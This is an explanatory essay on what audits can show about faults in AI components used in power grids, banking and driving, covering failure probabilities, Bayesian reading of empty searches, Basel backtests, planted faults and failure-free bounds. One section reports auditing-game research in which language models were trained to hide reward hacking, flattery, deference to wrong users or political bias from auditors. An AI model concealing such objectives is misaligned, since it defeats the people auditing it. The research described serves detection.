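# Auditing AI in Power, Finance and Transport: What Can Show That No Serious Faults Remain

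## What an audit of infrastructure AI is asked to show

In an audit of an AI component, people who did not build it examine whether it is fit for a stated use. Operators of power grids, banks and vehicle fleets increasingly need such audits for the learned components of their systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from code written line by line. Engineers choose an architecture and a set of examples, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the component's numerical parameters, sometimes many millions of them, until its outputs fit the examples.

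Auditors of conventional safety software can read the design documents and source code, and trace each requirement to the lines that implement it. They may also be able to read a neural network's parameters, but these explain very little. Auditors therefore have to rely mainly on how the network behaves, how its developers built it, and what the surrounding system does when the network makes a mistake. Clients and regulators usually want to know whether any serious faults remain. That question can mean several things, and evidence that settles one meaning can be worthless for another.

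### Three components in service

Grid operators plan by the N-1 rule. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025) defines it as requiring that the loss of any one important piece of equipment, whether a transformer, a generator or a line, leave the grid stable and inside its operating limits. Checking the rule means simulating each loss from the network's current state and repeating the simulations when that state changes. The simulations are slow, especially when they model the first seconds after a disturbance. According to *Explainable machine learning for real time frequency stability assessment* (2026), operators often simulate only some of the scenarios or use simplified models, which at worst can lead to an unforeseen blackout.

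A neural network trained on earlier simulations can return an approximate answer far faster. *Practical implementation and Operational Experience of Machine Learning Surrogate Model* (Giannuzzi, 2026) describes such a system at Terna, the Italian transmission operator. It combines boosted decision trees with a deep neural network to classify the state of the Italian grid in real time, and it has three applications for the national control room. How much harm a wrong classification can do depends on how far the operators act on it. Indian officials set out similar plans in September 2025 to extend AI from forecasting and scheduling to real-time risk detection on the national grid, according to Down To Earth's *India to deploy AI for real-time grid risk detection* (2025).

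The second example is a bank's fraud or credit model. A fraud model scores each payment, and the bank blocks or queries those above a threshold. A credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay. Card issuers have scored transactions with neural networks since the 1990s. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, treats a bank's malfunctioning AI model as an ordinary nuisance and contrasts it with a failed control system at an electric or water utility.

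Driving software, the third example, turns camera, radar and other sensor readings into steering and braking. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, carries paying passengers in several American cities. Automated emergency braking, the running example in *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), does less. It uses machine learning to sense the surroundings and overrides the driver when a crash looks imminent. It can do harm by failing to brake, and also by braking hard for an obstacle that is not there, which may cause a severe accident.

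### Who audits, and what they can see

In a bank, the first auditor is usually an internal validator, a team separate from the developers but working for the same employer. It can normally obtain the training data, the code, the development tests and the record of complaints. It has access to less when the bank buys the model or builds on someone else's. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, warns that pre-trained models often arrive without a record of where their code or training data came from. That leaves room for backdoors, accidental or malicious, which cause wrong behaviour only in particular circumstances.

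An outside assessor is more independent but often has less access. In British nuclear practice, the developer must demonstrate "production excellence", meaning good practice at every stage from specification to commissioning, and an independent party must then assess whether the finished system is fit for purpose. Adelard expects the same two-part approach for systems that contain AI, but finds both parts weakened. Good practice in AI development is still unsettled, so compliance is hard to define. The independent party can apply ordinary software analysis to the code that runs the model, for instance to prove that the code will not crash, but must mostly test the trained model as a black box.

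Regulators are starting by asking what AI utilities use. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) quotes the utility National Grid promising to supply "the inventory requested". Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls the exercise an audit, though at this stage it is closer to an inventory. Connecticut has not yet ordered such reports. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports a petition in which the state's attorney general says that his office knows utilities have used AI but that the extent of the use is not public. He wants details of each system, its human oversight and its outside vendors. An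 inventory contains no evidence about faults, but a regulator needs one to know which components to ask about.

### Fault, failure and demand on the grid

Consider a network that takes in the present state of a grid and one hypothetical line outage, and outputs "secure" or "insecure". Each such calculation is a demand, an occasion on which the component must act or decide. If the network outputs "secure" for an outage that would in truth overload another line, that is a failure. The fault is the defect behind it. Perhaps the training data held few hours of heavy solar export, and the network underestimates power flows in those hours. Such a fault can sit in a component for years without a single failure if the triggering conditions never arrive. (Grid engineers also use "fault" for a short circuit on the network, which is a different thing and can occur while the component works perfectly.)

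The operating domain is the set of conditions under which the operator means to use the component: certain network layouts, say, and loads up to the forecast peak. The operational profile adds how often each kind of demand occurs in real use. Write *F* for the set of demands in the operating domain on which the component fails, and *Q*(*x*) for the probability that the next demand is *x*. The probability of failure on demand is then

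*p* = Σ *Q*(*x*), summed over every *x* in *F*.

Under this formula, *p* can rise without any change to the network. Suppose the network makes an error on one demand in 100 during hours of heavy solar export and never at other times. If those hours make up 1% of demands, *p* is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If new solar farms raise the share to 10%, *p* becomes one in 1,000. Adelard makes the general point that an AI system's stated operating environment has to include the distribution of its inputs as well as their limits.

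The significance of a small failure probability also depends on the number of demands. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) lists 177 lines in the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test network for grid research. A control room that screened the loss of every line every 15 minutes would place 16,992 demands on the component a day, or about 6.2 million a year. At one failure in 10,000 demands, the component would fail about 620 times a year.

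Real profiles are also lopsided. *AI-enabled Data-driven tools for Proactive Dynamic Security Analysis of Power Transmission Systems* (Vaccaro, 2025) uses about 52,000 observations of the Italian system, of which 642, or roughly 1.2%, were insecure. A component that output "secure" every time would be right on nearly 99% of them and miss every dangerous state, so overall accuracy is close to meaningless. An auditor needs the rate of missed insecure states on its own. The insecure states also come in runs. A forecast built only on the previous 20 security labels reached an average precision of 0.50 one step ahead (random guessing would score about 0.012) and 0.13 ten steps ahead. Successive demands are therefore not independent, and a thousand from one quiet week provide much less information than a thousand spread across a year.

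### Why the specification is often missing

All of this presumes that somebody can say which outputs are wrong. A fault is a defect judged against a specification, a statement of required behaviour, and many learned components have no full specification. Adelard explains that developers use machine learning for tasks where nobody can write down the right output for every input; if they could, they would probably program the function conventionally. The written requirement therefore stays general, such as "identify humans in an image", and the training data serves as the detailed specification. The requirement and the data are likely to be inconsistent in places. Adelard therefore calls a fault in an AI component "contestable" and prefers "error", meaning any behaviour that does not meet the design intent. Changing the term helps less than it seems to, because designers had no intent for cases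 they never considered.

The gap varies widely between applications and is comparatively narrow for the grid. A screening network approximates a calculation that engineers can already do in full, but slowly. The auditor can solve the power-flow equations for any input to get the reference answer, so millions of test cases can be generated and evaluated without a human reviewer. Adelard holds that nobody can automate these tasks for AI models because they require human judgement. That is fair for image recognition but not for this class of component. The tests still leave open whether the equations and their input data describe the physical network.

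A bank has a harder time checking its model, because it may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until weeks later, if ever. When it refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so no record contains the right answer for that application.

Driving is harder still. Rueß and Burton describe roads as an open context, an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to define the desired behaviour for every set of conditions. They call the resulting difference between the intended and the specified function a semantic gap, and point out that current certification regimes assume correct and complete specifications before operation begins. For emergency braking, they propose a narrower requirement. Let *S* be the set of situations known to be safe, and let *EB*(*S*) be the situations that can result when the braking function acts in them. The requirement is that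 *EB*(*S*) ⊆ *S*, meaning that braking must never take the car out of the safe set. An auditor can in principle check this, but somebody has to list the situations in *S*, and the requirement is only as good as that list.

Even with a good specification, testing an AI system provides weaker evidence than testing conventional software. Testers of conventional software understand the program's logic, so they can concentrate on boundary values and infer what happens between them. A neural network's output can change sharply between neighbouring inputs, and defects can lie far from any expected boundary, so a passed test is weak evidence about similar cases. Developers commonly split one data set into training and test parts. If the whole set lacks night-time images, both parts lack them and the test result looks fine. Many models also output a confidence value, but Adelard finds little evidence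 that these values match the probability of being correct and advises against relying on them in operation.

Repair is also difficult because retraining changes behaviour across all inputs, including those the component used to handle well. A correction can therefore introduce new errors, and earlier test results no longer apply. Adelard adds that AI failures are systematic in principle, since a fixed model gives the same output for the same input. In practice, nobody can characterise the inputs that trigger these failures, so it makes more sense to treat them as random.

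Adelard therefore concludes that for all but the simplest applications it is currently infeasible for an AI component to achieve the reliability of conventional software. This is expert judgement based on known properties of trained models, not on measured failure rates. The conclusion also shifts from the reliability a component can achieve, in the chapter on feasibility, to the reliability anyone can show, in the closing summary. The arguments about testing and missing specifications support the claim about what can be shown. A component might be extremely reliable without anyone being able to demonstrate it, which for an auditor is nearly as bad as the component being unreliable.

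Adelard leaves room for nuclear operators to use AI, but moves the burden of justification from the AI component to the whole system. The system may tolerate the component's failures, catch them with monitors or human supervision, or bring benefits that outweigh them. For the component itself, Adelard recommends requirements that specify the range of inputs and the acceptable level of performance, with different levels for different errors where appropriate. For example, a tool that looks for structural defects in photographs might have to meet a stricter standard for large defects than for small ones.

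### Three claims an auditor might sign

The most sweeping claim is that the component has no faults. A single failure on any input that the specification covers refutes it. Testing can establish it only by covering every possible input, which is infeasible for images or grid states. Adelard expects any AI component to be wrong on some inputs and so to breach every requirement written in absolute terms. An auditor should presume that the claim is false, whatever the test results.

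A narrower claim is that the component has no fault of a named kind within a stated operating domain. On the grid, the claim might be that for every single-line outage, at any load up to the forecast peak, the network never outputs "secure" when another line would exceed its rating by more than 10%. One such output would refute the claim. A false alarm would not, nor would a miss at a load above the forecast peak. Because the claim is so specific, it can sometimes be proved mathematically.

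In *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026) train one neural network on the intact grid alone and estimate the grid's state after an outage by applying the network repeatedly until the answer stops changing. They derive conditions that guarantee this process converges, and use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to certify that a given neural network meets them. On the 118-bus system, the certified conditions held for every outage they tested. The certificate guarantees that the calculation will settle on an answer. The evidence that the answer is accurate comes from numerical tests, so a control room that took "certified" to mean "accurate" would be relying on something that has not been proved.

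The statistical claim is that the failure rate lies below a stated bound at a stated confidence, for instance below one in 10,000 demands at 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the procedure behind the claim would pass the component at most 5% of the time. The claim allows for faults, and no single failure refutes it. If the true rate were exactly at the bound, the component would fail twice on average in 20,000 further independent demands. It would fail three or more times in about a third of such trials, so three failures are little evidence against the claim. It would fail eight or more times in only about one in 900 trials, so an auditor who saw eight failures should reject the claim. A critic can also challenge the support for the bound without establishing the true rate, by showing that the test demands did not follow the operational profile or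 that the operator has since retrained the component.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) works towards a claim of this statistical type. According to the paper, the usual fast screening methods give no probabilistic guarantee that an outage they skip is safe. The proposed method audits the screening against the full power-flow calculation during operation. This bounds the rate of missed violations in each time window, even when grid conditions drift from those in the training data. The method needs a reference calculation to check against, which a bank does not have for a loan it refused.

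A component with a low failure rate can still have a serious fault. At 6.2 million demands a year, a component that fails once in a million demands still fails about six times a year, and the bound on its failure rate does not show whether those six failures are false alarms or missed overloads.

### What counts as serious

A fault is serious if the failures it causes could lead to death, a major outage or large financial loss. This definition is hard to apply in three kinds of case.

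Pendleton and colleagues use the unneeded fraud alert as their example of a mild AI failure. On the definition, a fraud model that flags thousands of honest payments a day does not have a serious fault, because frequency alone does not make a fault serious. But Adelard notes that operators may come to ignore a sensor that produces many false positives, even when an alarm is genuine. In a control room, repeated false alarms could lead somebody to dismiss the one warning that mattered. The auditor therefore has to apply the word "could" to the component in its actual setting, including the people who read its output, and cannot judge the fault from the output alone.

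A harder case is a component that meets an incomplete specification. A screening network might be correct for every single-line outage, but then a storm brings down a tower that carries two lines, the remaining lines overload, and a region loses power. Strictly speaking, the network has no fault, because the N-1 rule covers only the loss of one component. Adelard notes that an AI system may meet its requirements and still behave in an undesirable way. A finding of no serious fault would be true here, but of no use to the people without power. The sensible reading is that the defect lies in the specification, so an auditor has to judge both the component against its specification and the specification against the harm it is supposed to prevent. An auditor who has judged only the first should say so in the certificate.

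A fault that is minor in one system can be serious when many systems share it. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings to save energy. Suppose 400,000 buildings run the same controller and a fault makes a building draw an extra 5 kilowatts. Nobody would notice this in one building, but if it happened in all of them at once, the extra demand would be 2 gigawatts, about the output of two large power-station units. Suppose also that each controller fails on one demand in 10,000. If the failures are independent, about 40 buildings fail at any time and draw an extra 200 kilowatts between them. If one shared trigger causes all the failures, every building fails together once in 10,000 demands on average. The probability of failure on demand is the same in both cases, so a bound on it for a single controller doesn't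 show whether the buildings will fail together. Adelard raises the same concern about spreading a task over many identical AI systems, where one systematic fault can make them all fail. Varying the training slightly from copy to copy may not help if the copies share wrong data or an incomplete requirement. For a fleet, or for a credit model that many lenders buy from one vendor, the auditor has to assess how serious a fault would be across all the copies.

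Some harm at that level involves no faulty component. RAND's researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that overall performance began to slip as they raised the number of grid operators equipped with AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret these actions and respond to them. The result may not carry over to a real grid, but auditing each operator's component separately could not reveal this kind of hazard.

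## When a search that finds nothing is evidence

Auditors look for faults by running tests, reviewing training data or having a team try to provoke bad outputs, and many of these searches find nothing serious. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra warned in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing a program is a way "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

The remark is right about proof. One failed test proves that a fault exists, but no number of passed tests can rule out faults on untested inputs. There are exceptions, some of which Dijkstra discussed in the same essay, according to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all. For one fixed state of the 118-bus test grid, an auditor can run a screening network on each of the 177 single-line outages and compare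 every output with the full power-flow calculation. If they all agree, the network makes no mistakes in that state. An auditor cannot check the whole operating domain this way, because loads vary continuously.

The remark misleads when people take it to mean that passed tests are worthless. Even without proof, an auditor may want to know how probable a fault is, and a fault becomes less probable when a search that would very likely have found it finds nothing.

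### The probability that a fault remains

Suppose an auditor searches a component for one kind of fault, such as a tendency to miss overloads during heavy solar export. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the component has such a fault. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the search would find the fault if it were there. Assume for now that the search never reports a fault that does not exist.

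A search can then come back empty in two ways. Either the fault is present and the search misses it, which has probability π(1 − *d*), or there is no fault, which has probability 1 − π. Together these make 1 − π*d*. The probability that the fault is present, given that the search found nothing, is therefore

P(fault | nothing found) = π(1 − *d*) / (1 − π*d*).

| Probability of a fault before the search | After an empty search with *d* = 0.3 | After an empty search with *d* = 0.9 |
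|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 99% | 98.6% | 91% |

If a fault is as likely as not before the search, the better search leaves a 9% chance of one and the worse search leaves 41%, although both auditors would report that they found nothing. The bottom row is close to the situation of an auditor asked to confirm that a component has no faults of any kind, where even a good search hardly changes the chance of a fault. In the top row, the reassuring 3.6% comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, so a report that quotes such a figure should also state π and *d*.

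An empty search with detection probability *d* multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − *d*. Seven independent empty searches with *d* = 0.3 are therefore slightly stronger evidence than one with *d* = 0.9, since 0.7⁷ is about 0.08, compared with 0.1. But repeated searches are seldom independent, because they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose there is a 25% chance of an easy fault, which a search catches 95% of the time, a 25% chance of a hard fault, which it catches 10% of the time, and a 50% chance of no fault. One empty search lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 32%. Nearly all of that 32% is the probability of the hard fault, so a second empty search of the same kind lowers it only to 29%. An auditor who applied the average detection probability of 52.5% twice would have reported 18%.

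### The Basel backtest

Bank supervisors use a test with published detection probabilities. A bank's value-at-risk model estimates a loss that the bank's trading positions should exceed on only 1% of days. In a backtest, the bank compares this estimate with its actual results over about 250 trading days, roughly a year, and counts the days on which the loss was larger, called exceptions. Many value-at-risk models are much simpler than a neural network, but the test would work the same way for a learned component because it uses only the model's outputs.

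Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, where supervisors see little reason for concern. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the international rules on bank capital, gives the error probabilities. An accurate model falls in the green zone 89% of the time. A faulty model whose figure covers only 98% of days produces an average of five exceptions a year, twice as many as it should. It still falls in the green zone 43.9% of the time, so the detection probability for this fault is about 56%. For a model that covers only 97% of days, the detection probability rises to 87%.

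The backtest also raises false alarms, since an accurate model leaves the green zone in about 11% of years. If *a* is the probability of a false alarm, the formula becomes

P(fault | no alarm) = π(1 − *d*) / [π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)(1 − *a*)].

Suppose a supervisor thinks a model is equally likely to have 99% coverage or a faulty 98%. After a green result, the probability that the model is faulty is still 33%. If the faulty coverage is 97% instead, that probability is 13%.

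A model with 98% coverage instead of 99% has a meaningful error. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th, so the model understates the risk by roughly 12%. The understatement is larger if extreme losses are more common than the normal distribution implies. The test also ignores the size of each exception, so a ruinous loss counts the same as one that barely exceeds the limit.

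Trading results often include fees, which the Committee warns can hide a weak model. Banks therefore have to test the model against both their actual results and the results they would have had if their end-of-day positions had stayed unchanged. The higher of the two exception counts applies.

More data would help. With 1,000 days of results, the Committee's rule would start the amber zone at 15 exceptions, and the model with 98% coverage would stay green only about 10% of the time. But those 1,000 days take four years to collect, and by then the bank may have changed its positions and its model. All these probabilities assume that exceptions occur independently from day to day, which is doubtful in a market crisis.

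The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) acknowledges that no threshold catches all the bad models without also raising false alarms about many good ones. The Committee adopted the test anyway because it preferred a clear but imperfect standard to pure judgement. The main penalty for a poor result is a higher capital requirement. Under the current rules, the capital multiplier rises from 1.50 in the green zone to 2.00 in the red. This is a sensible use of a weak test, since a bank with a mediocre model has to hold more capital after a bad year and nobody has to declare the model sound. An auditor who wanted to prove that a model is accurate would need much stronger evidence than a green result from the same 250 days.

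### Planted faults

No published table gives the detection probability for most learned components, so auditors have to measure it. One way is to plant faults and see how many a search finds. The searchers must not know what the faults are.

Suppose somebody plants *S* faults, and the search finds *s* of them along with *n* real ones. If the real faults are about as easy to find as the planted ones, the search should have found the same share of each. The estimated number of real faults is then *nS*/*s*. If the search finds 15 of 20 planted faults and six real ones, the estimate is 6 × 20 / 15 = 8 real faults, two of which the search missed.

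The estimate fails when the search finds no real faults, which is the case that matters most here. *n* is then zero, so the estimate is zero too, regardless of how many planted faults the team found. A team that found 15 of the 20 planted faults would estimate that there are zero real faults, and so would a team that found only one.

The planted faults are still useful because they provide an estimate of *d*. The first team's detection probability is about 15/20, or 75%. If the chance of a real fault was 50% before the search, finding nothing lowers it to 20%. For the second team, with a detection probability of 5%, finding nothing lowers it only to 49%. Twenty planted faults are a small sample, however. The 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 20 runs from about 51% to 91%, so the chance of a remaining fault after the first team's search could be from 8% to 33%. Even a team that found all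 20 could claim with 95% confidence only that its detection probability was at least 86%.

The planted faults also have to resemble the real ones. For a grid screening network, an auditor could train some copies on data that leaves out hours of heavy solar export, or that contains wrong ratings for a few lines. The auditor would then mix these with normally trained copies. The result would measure how well the search finds those two kinds of fault, and little else. The normal copies are needed to show how often the searchers report a fault that nobody planted.

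### Auditing games

Researchers on language models have turned planting into a formal exercise called an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and blinded teams try to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The planted objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model. The developers had also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it.

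Counting each team as one trial gives a detection probability of 75%, but four trials are very few, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. If the odds of a concealed objective were even at the start, an empty search by a fifth team could leave the probability of one anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. All four teams also looked for the same planted objective, so the result is weak evidence of how they would have done on another. The game showed that auditors could find a concealed objective, but it did not measure a detection rate that anyone could use elsewhere.

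Recruiting people for such games is slow, and nobody can play the same game twice because they would already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. *AuditBench* consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others, such as favouring Russian interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular circumstances. An investigator agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length and then submits ten guesses. The run succeeds if any guess matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

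The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts. The success rate varied at least as much with how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the agent do worse.

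The detection rate also depended on the behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17. When the researchers gave it summaries of conversations that another auditing program had held with the model, detections of the concern for animal welfare fell to 37 and detections of the deference rose to 41. A single overall detection probability would hide these differences. In one case, the planted behaviour was enthusiasm that grew over the course of a conversation. The summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

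These success rates are not quite the *d* of the formula. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and the agent knew there was one to find, so the results do not measure how often it would accuse a clean model. The agent also always submitted ten guesses, which somebody with the answer then marked. A real audit has no answer to mark against, and a list of ten suspicions may be of little use even if one of them is right. These features make the task easier than a real audit, and Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours which emerge gradually in training may be harder to find than the ones they planted. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator would probably find more.

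Even if 58% were the right figure for an audit, a search that found nothing would still leave a 30% chance of a fault, assuming even odds of one beforehand. At 22.2%, the chance would be 44%. These numbers don't apply directly to a fraud model or a grid network, but the method does. An auditor who has never tried it on the component being audited has no measured *d* to report.

### What access does to the detection probability

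An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs to a system and observe the outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough. They distinguished it from white-box access, which lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations and retrain it, and from outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's test results.

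Black-box auditors must guess which inputs matter, and their guesses bias the results. They also cannot test a system's parts separately, such as a model without the filter that screens its outputs. A developer who knows the tests in advance can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Deliberately concealed faults may escape input–output testing.

Information about training can make an empty search much stronger evidence, as the earlier example of the screening network shows. The network made an error on one demand in 100 during heavy solar export, and those hours made up 1% of all demands. An auditor who draws 5,000 independent test cases from the operational profile has a 61% chance of seeing no error, so *d* is 39%. An auditor with access to the training data might notice how few hours of heavy solar export it contains, and running 500 tests in those conditions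 would give a 99% chance of seeing an error. If a fault of this kind was as likely as not before testing, an empty result from the first auditor leaves a 38% chance that it exists, and one from the second leaves less than 1%.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum needed for an informative audit. Outputs are direct evidence of how the particular system behaves, and auditors can query a system repeatedly, using the same approach whatever the model's design. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of giving outsiders more access. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Neither paper settles which audits need more than black-box access.

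The results of Sheshadri and colleagues are not very favorable to white-box methods. On one relatively easy group of models, tools that read or altered the internal calculations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models they lowered it by an average of 3.8 points, and they never beat the best black-box tools. One tool, meant to make models more honest, caused them to report faults they did not have and sent the agent after false leads. But the best black-box tools required control over the exact text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window does not offer. The benchmark also did not test access to training data, which may well be the access most worth negotiating for with grid and bank models, because it shows the auditor where to look. Casper and colleagues more modestly recommend that every audit disclose the access and methods behind it. That recommendation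 holds in any case, because a reader cannot judge *d* without that disclosure.

### Estimates from overlapping and rare findings

Planting faults requires someone to guess in advance what real ones look like. Capture–recapture avoids this by comparing the real faults that two reviewers find. Ecologists count animals the same way, by marking those in a first catch and seeing how many turn up in a second.

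Suppose one reviewer of a credit model finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults, which suggests that the second reviewer found about half of all the faults that exist. The total would then be about 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The two lists together contain 16 different faults, so about four would remain undetected.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that all faults are equally hard to find. The second assumption is usually false, and the error makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose a component has ten easy faults, which each reviewer finds with probability 90%, and ten hard ones, which each finds with probability 10%. On average, each reviewer finds ten faults, and about eight appear on both lists. The estimated total is roughly 12, nearly all of which the reviewers have already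 found, so they would conclude that few faults remain. In fact about eight remain, nearly all of them hard. The estimate is also too low when reviewers use the same tools or the same test data. If neither reviewer finds any faults, there is no overlap from which to estimate the total.

Another estimate gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has yet seen. Alan Turing devised it for wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it after the war. If *f*₁ is the number of kinds observed exactly once in *n* observations, the probability is approximately *f*₁/*n*. So when almost every kind seen so far has turned up many times, the next observation will probably not be of a new kind.

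Software-testing researcher Marcel Böhme brought the Good–Turing estimate to fuzz testing, in which an automated tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. He counts every distinct behaviour, such as a new path through the code, whether or not the program fails, so the estimate can be informative before anyone has seen a failure. If each new kind of failure would also appear as a new behaviour, the chance of finding a new behaviour is an approximate upper limit on the chance of finding a new kind of failure.

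Applying this to a neural network takes care, because a typical network runs the same sequence of operations on every input, so code paths can't distinguish one input from another. For grid screening, an auditor could group test cases by the set of lines that overload after an outage. If 200,000 cases drawn from the operational profile produce 40 sets that occur only once, the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is about 40 in 200,000, or one in 5,000. A control room with 6.2 million demands a year would meet about 1,200 such cases. The estimate covers only unfamiliar situations, and the network may still be wrong in some familiar ones. It also requires test cases drawn at random, so it doesn't apply when a fuzzer steers towards inputs that look promising.

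### Old flaws in well-reviewed software

Faults found years later are another check on how good earlier searches were. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a video library that is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. A mistake made in 2003 became a security flaw in 2010, and every fuzzer and human reviewer since then had missed it.

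Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that automated tools had run the faulty line of FFmpeg five million times. If each run had independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the flaw, the chance of all five million missing it would have been about 0.7%. The real chance per run was almost certainly lower, because the inputs hardly ever created the unusual conditions that trigger the flaw. An auditor who reports only the number of tests has therefore said very little about *d*.

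Search effort still counts when it is spread over different places. The Mythos run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which of about a thousand runs would succeed, and together they cost just under $20,000. The detection probability therefore applies to the whole campaign. A team that had paid for only 50 runs would most likely have missed this flaw.

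The ages of these flaws do not show how likely human review is, on average, to detect a flaw, because the list omits those that earlier reviewers caught. Two searches of Firefox allow a slightly fairer comparison. According to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. If most of the 271 were already in version 148, the first search caught fewer than one in ten of the vulnerabilities that the two searches found between them. This figure is rough because the searches may have involved different amounts of effort.

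Anthropic is describing its own product here. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that the company has not released the details. But outside security firms did most of the work of assessing 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real. The dispute hardly matters for the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws, which now have patches, because earlier reviewers missed them.

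Mythos also searched curl, a data-transfer program installed in billions of devices, and found almost nothing. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), reports that the scan covered 178,000 lines of code and claimed five confirmed vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity, and he expected others to turn up. By late May, curl had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). At most one of them came from the Mythos scan. If all twelve were in the code that Mythos examined, its detection probability for flaws of this kind was about 8%, though some may have entered the code later or been known already.

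In November an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs (Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). By then they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, but some were reported before the May scan, so the total does not measure what the scan missed.

In May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and the reports were better than ever. Yet the project had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. This is much stronger evidence against severe flaws than the single scan was, because many people were looking with different tools, and most of them hoped to find one. Few learned components in banks or control rooms get nearly this much scrutiny.

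## How much failure-free operation is needed

The demands in an operating record come from real use, so an auditor does not have to estimate how likely testers were to look in the right place, as they would with a search. If a component has met *n* demands without a failure, the auditor can calculate an upper limit on its probability of failure on demand from *n* alone. The required number of demands is manageable for modest targets but too large to reach in practice for the targets in flight-critical software.

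### The bound from a record without failures

Let *p* be the probability of failure on demand, and suppose that demands are independent and that *p* never changes. The component gets through one demand with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* demands with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long run without failures would take remarkable luck. The auditor therefore picks a small probability α, often 5%, and rules out every value of *p* for which the chance of such a run is below α. The largest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = α. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so at confidence 1 − α

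*p* ≤ −ln(α) / *n*.

At 95% confidence, the limit is about 3/*n*, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. At 99%, it is about 4.6/*n*. To support a claim that *p* is below one in 10,000, a component needs 30,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence, or 46,000 at 99%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates these figures for both demands and hours, since the same formula applies to a component that runs continuously. Supporting a claim of less than one failure per billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or about 342,000 years. With a thousand identical copies running in parallel, it would still take 342 years.

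The bound also gives a quick way to check claims about a component in service. Showing that a component fails less than once a year on average takes three years' worth of demands without a failure, however many demands it receives in a year. For the control room that screens 6.2 million outages a year, that means about 18.6 million screenings without a failure.

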